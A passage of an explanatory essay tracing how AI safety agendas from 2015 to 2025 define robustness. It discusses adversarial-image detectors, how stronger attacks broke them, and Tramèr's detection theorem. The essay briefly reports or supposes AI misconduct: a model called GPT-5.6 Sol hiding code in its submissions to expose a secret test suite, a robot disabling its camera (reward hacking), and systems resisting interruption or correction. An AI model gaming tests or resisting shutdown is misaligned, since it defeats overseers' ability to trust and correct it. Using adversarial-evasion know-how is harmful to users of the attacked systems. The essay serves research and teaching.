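*n* = ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the method then misses at most ε more of the aliens than intended. The table shows the result for a threshold that aims to miss 5%, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, which together guarantee that the alarm catches at least 90% of aliens.

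| Share of aliens (α) | Examples needed in each dataset |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million |

The method needs much less data in practice. In simulations with a detection target of 98% and 1% aliens, it detected 71% of the aliens with 100 examples in each dataset and 93% with 10,000. With 10% aliens and 10,000 examples, it detected 97.5%. On the six standard datasets, false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending on the data and the share of aliens.

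The method requires future aliens to come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set, which limits it more than the sample size does. The guarantee does not cover a species that reaches the river a year later or an attacker who chooses inputs to avoid the alarm. Liu and colleagues say that a guarantee of this type makes no sense against an adversary. The method covers only part of what Dietterich meant by unknown unknowns, because the scientists must already have collected examples of the unknown species and know roughly how common they are.

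The paper's acknowledgments list the Future of Life Institute, Huawei and the National Science Foundation, so the Institute paid for only part of the work. Dan Hendrycks was a co-author.

### Looking for attacks inside the network

Li's project dealt with the adversaries that this guarantee excludes. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) asked whether an altered image leaves traces inside the network it fools. The paper lists the Future of Life Institute as its only funder, so of the three it is most clearly a result of the Institute's funding.

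Image networks contain *convolutional layers*, which slide many small filters over a picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers that shows where its pattern occurs. Li and Li calculated simple statistics for each grid, such as the smallest and largest values, the median and the quartiles. They also measured how far the numbers departed from those of normal images along the main directions in which normal images vary.

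An earlier detector had looked even better, with more than 99% accuracy. It relied on one layer of the network VGG-16, where some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the average in directions that hardly affect the network's answer. Li and Li rejected it because an attacker who knew about it could remove these deviations without weakening the attack.

Their final detector checks an image layer by layer. At each layer, a simple classifier accepts images that look normal and passes the rest to the next layer. The detector labels an image adversarial only if every classifier flags it. For AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, the researchers set each classifier to keep about 97% of adversarial images. After the network's five convolutional layers, about 86% (0.97⁵) of adversarial images should remain.

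Li and Li trained the detector on 2,000 images altered with the method of Szegedy and colleagues and on 45,000 normal ones. On new images of the same kinds, its accuracy was 83.4% for AlexNet and 90.7% for VGG-16. It also recognised a type of attack it had never seen, meaningless patterns that a network takes for objects, with 97.3% accuracy. Many altered images were also easy to repair. After Li and Li replaced each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block, the correct label was among AlexNet's or VGG-16's five best guesses for 73% of the altered images, up from almost none, compared with 86.5% for the unaltered images.

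The paper also describes when a network should refuse to answer. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong guess on a manipulated image, 1 for a wrong guess on a normal image, and 2 for refusing, and the network errs on 2% of normal images. If *p* is the probability that somebody manipulated the image, the average penalty for answering is 0.02 × (1 − *p*) + 10*p*, so the network should refuse once *p* exceeds about 20%. When Li and Li tried such a rule on equal numbers of normal and altered images, a low penalty for refusing made the network reject every altered image but also many normal ones. With a higher penalty, it accepted more of the normal images but also some altered ones.

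Li and Li expected their detector to be hard to attack because the strongest attacks calculate how each pixel affects the result, which is difficult with statistics such as maximums and percentiles. But the detector failed against a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade it. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested it on two sets of small pictures, and it wrongly flagged 92% of normal images in one set and 98% in the other.

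These two figures need some caution, because Carlini and Wagner describe a detector that flags an image if any layer marks it as suspicious, which is the reverse of Li and Li's rule. The first layer's result doesn't depend on how the layers are combined. That layer alone caught 62% of adversarial images in one set while flagging 37% of normal ones, and caught 56% while flagging 40% in the other. Li and Li had reported that the first layer of VGG-16 could clear more than 80% of normal images without a mistake.

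### Why detection is not the easier problem

Open Philanthropy had supported Florian Tramèr's research at Stanford. He proved that detecting an altered image is closer in difficulty to recognising what it shows than it seems. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to turn any detector that withstands changes of size ε into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2.

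Given a picture, the classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier uses the picture's label. Otherwise, it searches for an accepted picture within a distance of ε/2 and uses that picture's label.

If an attacker has moved a picture by at most ε/2, the search will succeed, because the original picture lies within that distance and the detector accepts it. The picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector gives the correct label to every picture it accepts within ε of the original, so the classifier's answer is correct. Engineers use the same argument to show that a code able to detect a certain number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

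This gives a quick test of any new detector. If a detector withstands changes of 8/255 on 90% of a standard set of small pictures, that result implies a classifier that withstands changes of 4/255 on 90% of them. The best known classifier in 2021 managed about 79%. Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The detector by Li and Li was not in the sample. Most of the detectors' makers had tried only a fixed set of attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

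Searching for an accepted picture may take an impractical amount of computing, so the theorem shows only that a good detector would imply a very slow classifier. A good detector could therefore still exist if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts that they can, since the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing does. Results for detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One such detector provably handled 37% of pictures under changes of 8/255, and one such classifier 39% under changes of 4/255.

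The proof requires a distance measure under which the size of two combined changes is at most the sum of their sizes. The size of a sticker isn't such a measure, so the theorem doesn't cover a stop sign altered with a sticker. It also doesn't apply to unfamiliar insects, because they aren't small alterations of familiar ones.

Tramèr thought that, among defences without a mathematical guarantee, only *adversarial training*, in which developers train the classifier itself on altered pictures, had held up over time. Defences with guarantees have also improved slowly. In the 2026 verification competition, the classifier trained to withstand changes of 8/255 still had no guarantee for most of its test pictures.

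The mistake of testing a defence only against fixed attacks outlived the image detectors, as Nasr and colleagues showed for language models in 2025.

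## How later agendas divided the same problems

Most of the funded projects on trained models treated robustness as a measurable property, such as a network's error rate on altered images. Later AI safety agendas increasingly did the same. In the 2015 document, "robust" described a system that people can rely on whatever the source of failure, but by 2018 robustness was one of three areas in a DeepMind scheme.

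### From five risks to three areas

Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who had both commented on the priorities document, published a list of their own in October 2015. In Communications of the ACM's *Rise of Concerns About AI*, they named five classes of risk:

- bugs, meaning programming errors but also bad behaviour in situations that nobody foresaw
- cyberattacks, including the manipulation of training data
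- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which people instruct a system badly, as when a car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible drives at 125 mph
- shared autonomy, meaning accidents that happen when control passes between people and machines
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth

The first four correspond roughly to verification, security, validity and control, but unforeseen inputs moved to the heading for programming errors. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that cars and home robots must perform well on "surprising or confusing inputs", and called this property robustness. In their video accompanying the article, Dietterich gave the example of a medical program whose patient has a new disease. So within nine months, one of the priorities document's commenters was using "robust" in nearly the narrow sense. The priorities document is not among the article's ten references.

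Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, covered only accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an office cleaning robot and sorted them by where the design process went wrong:

- The designers chose the wrong objective. The robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect), or disable its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
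- The designers know what they want but can't check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask about every object. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective is right, but learning goes wrong. The robot may try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or use in a factory what it learned in an office (distributional shift).

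Amodei and his co-authors cited both the open letter and the 2015 document, which they described as covering several other topics along with a briefer discussion of accidents. They mentioned security only in a list of related problems.

The Future of Life Institute's map of the field, which Richard Mallah last edited in January 2017, borrows heavily from the 2015 document, from *Concrete Problems* and from two agendas of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It keeps the 2015 document's four headings and adds a fifth, "foundations", for mathematical and philosophical questions that affect several of the others, such as how a machine should estimate the probability of a mathematical statement that it hasn't had time to work out. The 2015 document had put such questions under long-term validity, and had put the problem of trusting a rewritten program under verification. Mallah called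 the whole field "AI safety, robustness, and beneficence", often shortened to AI safety, so robustness was now one of three terms in the name. His table of contents lists "Robustness to distributional shift" five levels down.

DeepMind's scheme grew out of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of tests in small simulated worlds. In these worlds, an agent earns a visible reward while the researchers score it with a second, hidden function. For a vacuum cleaner, the visible reward could be the dirt collected and the hidden score the cleanliness of the floor. If the two functions differ, the agent faces a specification problem. If they agree and the agent still fails, for instance because the test world differs from the training world, it faces a robustness problem. The two learning algorithms the researchers tried became good at earning the visible reward but failed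 the specification problems. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm could detect that the reward was wrong.

In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added assurance as a third area in the first post on DeepMind's safety blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Specification now meant making a system's behaviour match what its operators intend, robustness meant keeping the system within safe limits when conditions change or somebody interferes, and assurance meant understanding and controlling it while it runs. Two months later, DeepMind researchers listed this post and the 2015 document among the earlier classifications they had built on.

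### Two agendas from 2025

Google DeepMind's agenda of April 2025 sorts risks by who, if anyone, intends harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguished four areas:

- *Misuse*: a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
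- *Mistakes*: the system causes harm without knowing that it would.
- *Structural risks*: harm results from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one is at fault.

They said these areas could overlap and didn't cover everything, and they addressed only misuse and misalignment. They considered only harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, which excluded a self-driving car crash. They expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent severe harm from mistakes, as it already does for human mistakes.

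Shah and his co-authors still use the word "robust", but mainly for one step of their plan against misalignment. Developers first improve people's ability to judge the model's output, then use these judgements to train the model, and finally widen the range of training situations so that the model behaves well in new ones. The aim of this last step, called robust training, is a model that will "robustly do what we want". Russell and his co-authors had explained "robust" in almost the same words, but they applied the phrase to the whole subject. In case training fails, Shah and his co-authors would treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting its access and monitoring what it does.

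A month later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) returned to the engineering vocabulary. More than 100 people from 11 countries had discussed a draft at a conference in Singapore in April. The final text groups technical research into risk assessment, development and control. It divides development into specification and validation, design and implementation, and verification. Its glossary explains verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?"

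The two questions are the same as in the 2015 document, but several definitions have changed. Verification now includes any "qualitative or quantitative justifications", whereas in 2015 it was about proving formal properties. "Validity" now describes how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary, "often in a feedback loop", which brings it closer to the control theory used in thermostats. The glossary has no entry for robustness. Security appears in the subtitle as a quality of good systems but is no longer a main heading.

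The compilers drew on 13 recent frameworks, all from 2021 or later, and the 2015 document isn't among them. Shah and colleagues don't mention it either when they compare their plan with Anthropic's and OpenAI's and list earlier reviews. The latest of these agendas to clearly acknowledge the document is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which presents many of its directions as approaches to the document's "broader priorities".

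A missing citation is weak evidence against influence. This is especially true of the Singapore text, because Russell and Tegmark sat on the committee that planned it, Tegmark helped to coordinate the writing, and Mallah took part. But the shared wording does little to establish influence, since software engineers had long used both questions and the compilers credit "the classic safety engineering framework".

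### Five failures under seven schemes

The table applies each scheme's definitions to the same five failures. Most placements are inferences, because few of the authors discussed these exact cases. The Singapore text covers only general-purpose AI, so its entries for the car assume that such a system is driving.

| Scheme | A car trained on dry roads meets snow | Somebody alters a stop sign | A game agent exploits its score | A training library has an overflow bug | Operators can't stop a running system |
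|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 document | Validity | Security | Validity | Verification | Control |
| Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) | Bugs | Bugs or cyberattacks | Sorcerer's Apprentice | Bugs | Shared autonomy, in part |
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Distributional shift | Left to security research | Reward hacking | An accident, but without a heading | A remark under side effects |
| Future of Life Institute's map (2017) | Validation | Security | Validation | Verification | Control, or validation if the system resists |
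| DeepMind (2018) | Robustness | Robustness | Specification | No clear place | Assurance |
| Shah and colleagues (2025) | Mistakes | No clear place | Misalignment if the agent knows better, otherwise mistakes | Mistakes at most | Misalignment if the system resists |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | Verification or validation | Verification or validation | Specification and validation | Implementation and verification | Control |

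The schemes classify the car's failure in snow differently because they sort by different criteria. Russell and his co-authors asked which part of a guarantee had failed, which here is the assumption φ that roads are dry. Amodei and colleagues asked at which stage the designers went wrong. In the Singapore scheme, the car fails verification if the written specification requires safe driving in any weather. If the specification mentions only dry roads, the car meets it, and the failure is one of validation because the specification is at fault. The Singapore glossary has no separate term for an assumption about the environment.

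The choice of criterion also affects how much attention a failure gets. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent might overload a power grid because it wrongly but confidently believes that a region needs more electricity. This example illustrates one of their paper's five main problems. In 2025, Shah and colleagues described an agent that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They used this example to illustrate mistakes, a category their plan leaves out.

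DeepMind's 2018 scheme groups snow on road signs with vandalism of them, which is reasonable because developers can train a network on both snowy and altered signs. But a vandal can search for the alteration most likely to fool the network. If one sticker position in a thousand makes the network misread a sign, randomly placed stickers will fool it on one sign in a thousand, while a vandal with a copy of the network can find that position beforehand and fool every car that uses it. An average error rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk from vandalism.

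For this reason, some authors divide robustness again. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which presents a method for arguing that an autonomous system is safe, separates natural variation, such as bad weather or sensor noise, from deliberate attacks. Developers can leave out protection against attacks only if a team of experts approves their reasons. The definitions of Shah and colleagues don't clearly cover the vandal, who is an adversary but neither the user nor the AI.

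When a system exploits the way it is scored, six of the seven schemes place the fault in what people asked for. In the 2025 DeepMind agenda, it also matters whether the system knew that its developer would object. A simple game agent that circles round a bonus probably does not know this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid code in its submissions to reveal a secret test suite, is a better candidate for misalignment. The distinction is hard to apply because the agenda defines knowing very broadly, to include an "instinctive" bias picked up in training.

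If a training library stores scores as signed 16-bit integers, which can't exceed 32,767, a score one point higher wraps round to −32,768. Training then penalizes the agent for its highest scores and teaches it to stop early, which looks like the result of a badly chosen objective. Amodei and colleagues included implementation errors in their definition of an accident but gave them no section, and neither of the two DeepMind schemes has a heading that clearly fits them. Machine-learning researchers tend to take their libraries for granted, but engineers can state exactly what it means for a number not to overflow, so this failure is a good candidate for the machine-checked proofs that AI systems can now write.

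Operators may be unable to stop a system because they notice too late, because nobody built a switch, or because the system resists. Dietterich and Horvitz raised the first case with the example of pilots who take over from an autopilot without understanding the situation. Mallah put operators' means of control under control, and the machine's incentive to resist under validation. In 2017, Leike and colleagues classed safe interruption as a specification problem, because an agent that avoids interruption is following a reward that doesn't account for interruption. A year later, DeepMind moved it to assurance, along with other ways of controlling a running system, which is close to the 2015 heading of control.

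### What the 2015 scheme anticipated

Three ideas from the 2015 document recur in the later agendas: false assumptions, wrong objectives and scarce human judgement.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that most machine-learning systems come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which they have to perform well only if the data in use have the same distribution as the training data. This contract is φ, applied to a trained model. They also reviewed ways to weaken it. The simplest is *importance weighting*, which counts each labelled example *x* with a weight of

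*p**(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)

where *p*₀ is the distribution in the training and test data and *p** the distribution in use. Take again the road-sign network that errs on 1% of signs by day and 30% by night, with night scenes making up 2% of the test photographs but half of what the driver meets. Each night photograph then counts 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 times and each day photograph 0.5 / 0.98 = 0.51 times. The weighted error is

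0.02 × 25 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.51 × 1% = 15.5%

which is the driver's true error rate.

The method gives noisy estimates when few test examples resemble the new conditions. A set of 1,000 test photographs contains only 20 night scenes, and each mistake on one of them raises the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone can easily shift the result by 5 points. For a car with no data from snow, *p*₀ is zero and the weight is infinite. The calculation also assumes covariate shift, which Amodei and colleagues called untestable because the labels in the new conditions are missing. None of this would have surprised a statistician three years earlier. The 2015 document had no comparable method, but it had identified the question that such methods answer.

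The vacuum cleaner of 2015 and the cleaning robot of 2016 are almost the same example of a machine with a wrong objective. Russell and his co-authors wanted people to write a better requirement for it. Amodei and colleagues looked for remedies that would work for many tasks, since almost any task involves things, such as a vase in the robot's path, that nobody thought to mention. One idea is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. If the penalty measures the distance from the starting state, the robot will also try to stop people from moving things. If it compares the result with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, someone has to define "nothing", because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box can cause harm.

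The call to use human judgement where it matters most reappeared in 2016 as scalable oversight, now applied to training rather than operation. Amodei and colleagues asked how a system can learn from a few expensive judgements, and suggested starting with a simple experiment in which an agent sees its reward in only a random 10% of its attempts. In 2025, Shah and colleagues described a different difficulty, comparing overseers to someone trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. More time wouldn't help such a person much. One of their proposals is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge only has to decide whether a particular objection is right.

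### Where the later agendas differ

Russell and his co-authors pictured an agent made of modules, including one that holds its goals. Such an agent would pursue the wrong goal because somebody wrote the wrong goal down. A trained model gets its goal from training, so developers may reward the right behaviour and still get a model that behaves well for some other reason, and the difference may show only in new situations. Later agendas gave misalignment its own heading because of this possibility. The four headings of 2015 split it between validity (the model learned the wrong thing) and control (it resists correction).

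A system can also do damage during training, before it is finished. Amodei and colleagues noted that engineers can often protect a learning robot helicopter with a fixed rule that makes it climb when it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when designers know everything that could go wrong, which Amodei and colleagues doubted was possible for an agent that runs a power grid. None of the 2015 agenda's four headings covers harm during learning. Control comes closest, but the agenda defines it as applying after a system "begins to operate".

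The second difference is in the kind of evidence the agendas sought. Amodei and colleagues praised the formal verification of the US aircraft collision-avoidance system, but wrote that for modern machine learning such verification is "often not feasible". They proposed experiments instead, and the gridworlds were meant as a test suite for different agents. Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that methods with general guarantees might not be ready in time. They listed formal methods among the longer-term bets worth funding. For systems in use they proposed *safety cases*, structured arguments based on evidence such as a skilled team's failure to get past the safeguards. The type of safety case closest to a proof would show from a model's inner workings that it produces only safe outputs, and they considered the field far from achieving this.

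Unlike proofs, the gridworlds include a hidden function that lets researchers measure the gap between ψ and what people wanted. This works only because the researchers wrote both functions themselves, and nobody can write the hidden one for a chatbot or a hospital.

The role of attackers also changed. In the near-term part of the 2015 document, they are mostly intruders who exploit programming errors. In *Concrete Problems*, security covers whatever "a malicious adversary" can do to a machine-learning system, and in the later literature attackers are mainly a source of inputs. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) accordingly treats prompt injection as an adversarial robustness problem. It groups robustness with safety, and security with privacy, because each pair relies on similar defences.

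A paying customer who asks a model to help break into a power station isn't an unauthorised party in the 2015 sense. Amodei and colleagues separated such "abuse" from security in 2016. Mallah listed misuse last under security in his map and called technical work on it "very underexplored". By 2025, misuse was one of the two risks in DeepMind's plan. DeepMind's remedy is close to the old idea of security, since it aims to keep bad actors from gaining access to a model's dangerous abilities, for instance by reserving them for vetted users.

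### Robustness as the whole or as a part

The best argument for the wide sense of "robust" is that it covers every failure. A car that people can rely on has to cope with snow, stickers, bad instructions, faulty libraries and missing off switches, and an engineer who uses the word this way has to ask about all five. The table gives this argument some support, since every failure has a place in the 2015 scheme, the Institute's map and the Singapore text, all of which combine verification, validation and control. The gaps appear in schemes that focus on the behaviour of trained models.

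The definition is so wide that no experiment can show how robust a car is in the 2015 sense, and two honest engineers could disagree about it indefinitely. The definition also covers more than the four headings do, because systems that each meet the requirements under all four, such as trading programs, can still do harm together.

The first argument for the narrow sense of robustness is that researchers can measure it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines robustness as how well a system works on examples whose distribution differs from the training distribution. One measure is the share of pictures whose labels provably stay the same under every tiny change. People can use such measures to compare models, and regulators can check them. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level" of robustness and obliges the European Commission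 to encourage benchmarks for it. The duties for these systems will start to apply only in December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

A robustness score covers only the changes that someone chose to measure. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) separates resistance to tiny attacks from the ability to cope with larger shifts, so even the narrow sense of robustness contains at least two properties, and a good result for one doesn't guarantee the other. Developers also have an incentive to train for a benchmark. This can lead to "specification overfitting", a form of Goodhart's law in which a system does well on the chosen measure at the expense of the measure's purpose. And a buyer who reads that a car is robust will probably understand the word in the wide sense, even if the maker tested only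 the car's cameras.

The narrow sense is more useful for research because people can find out that a claim about it is false. Using it does little harm as long as another word keeps the remaining questions together, as "safety" does today. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* adopts a definition of AI safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about "inputs, goals, training data, or deployment conditions". This covers almost the same problems as the 2015 sense of "robust", but it leaves out benefit. Russell and his co-authors wanted AI whose benefits are guaranteed, whereas a translation program that refuses every request avoids harm without benefiting anyone. Tests such as AgentDojo, which count completed tasks as well as successful attacks, therefore come closer to the 2015 idea than a measure of harm alone.
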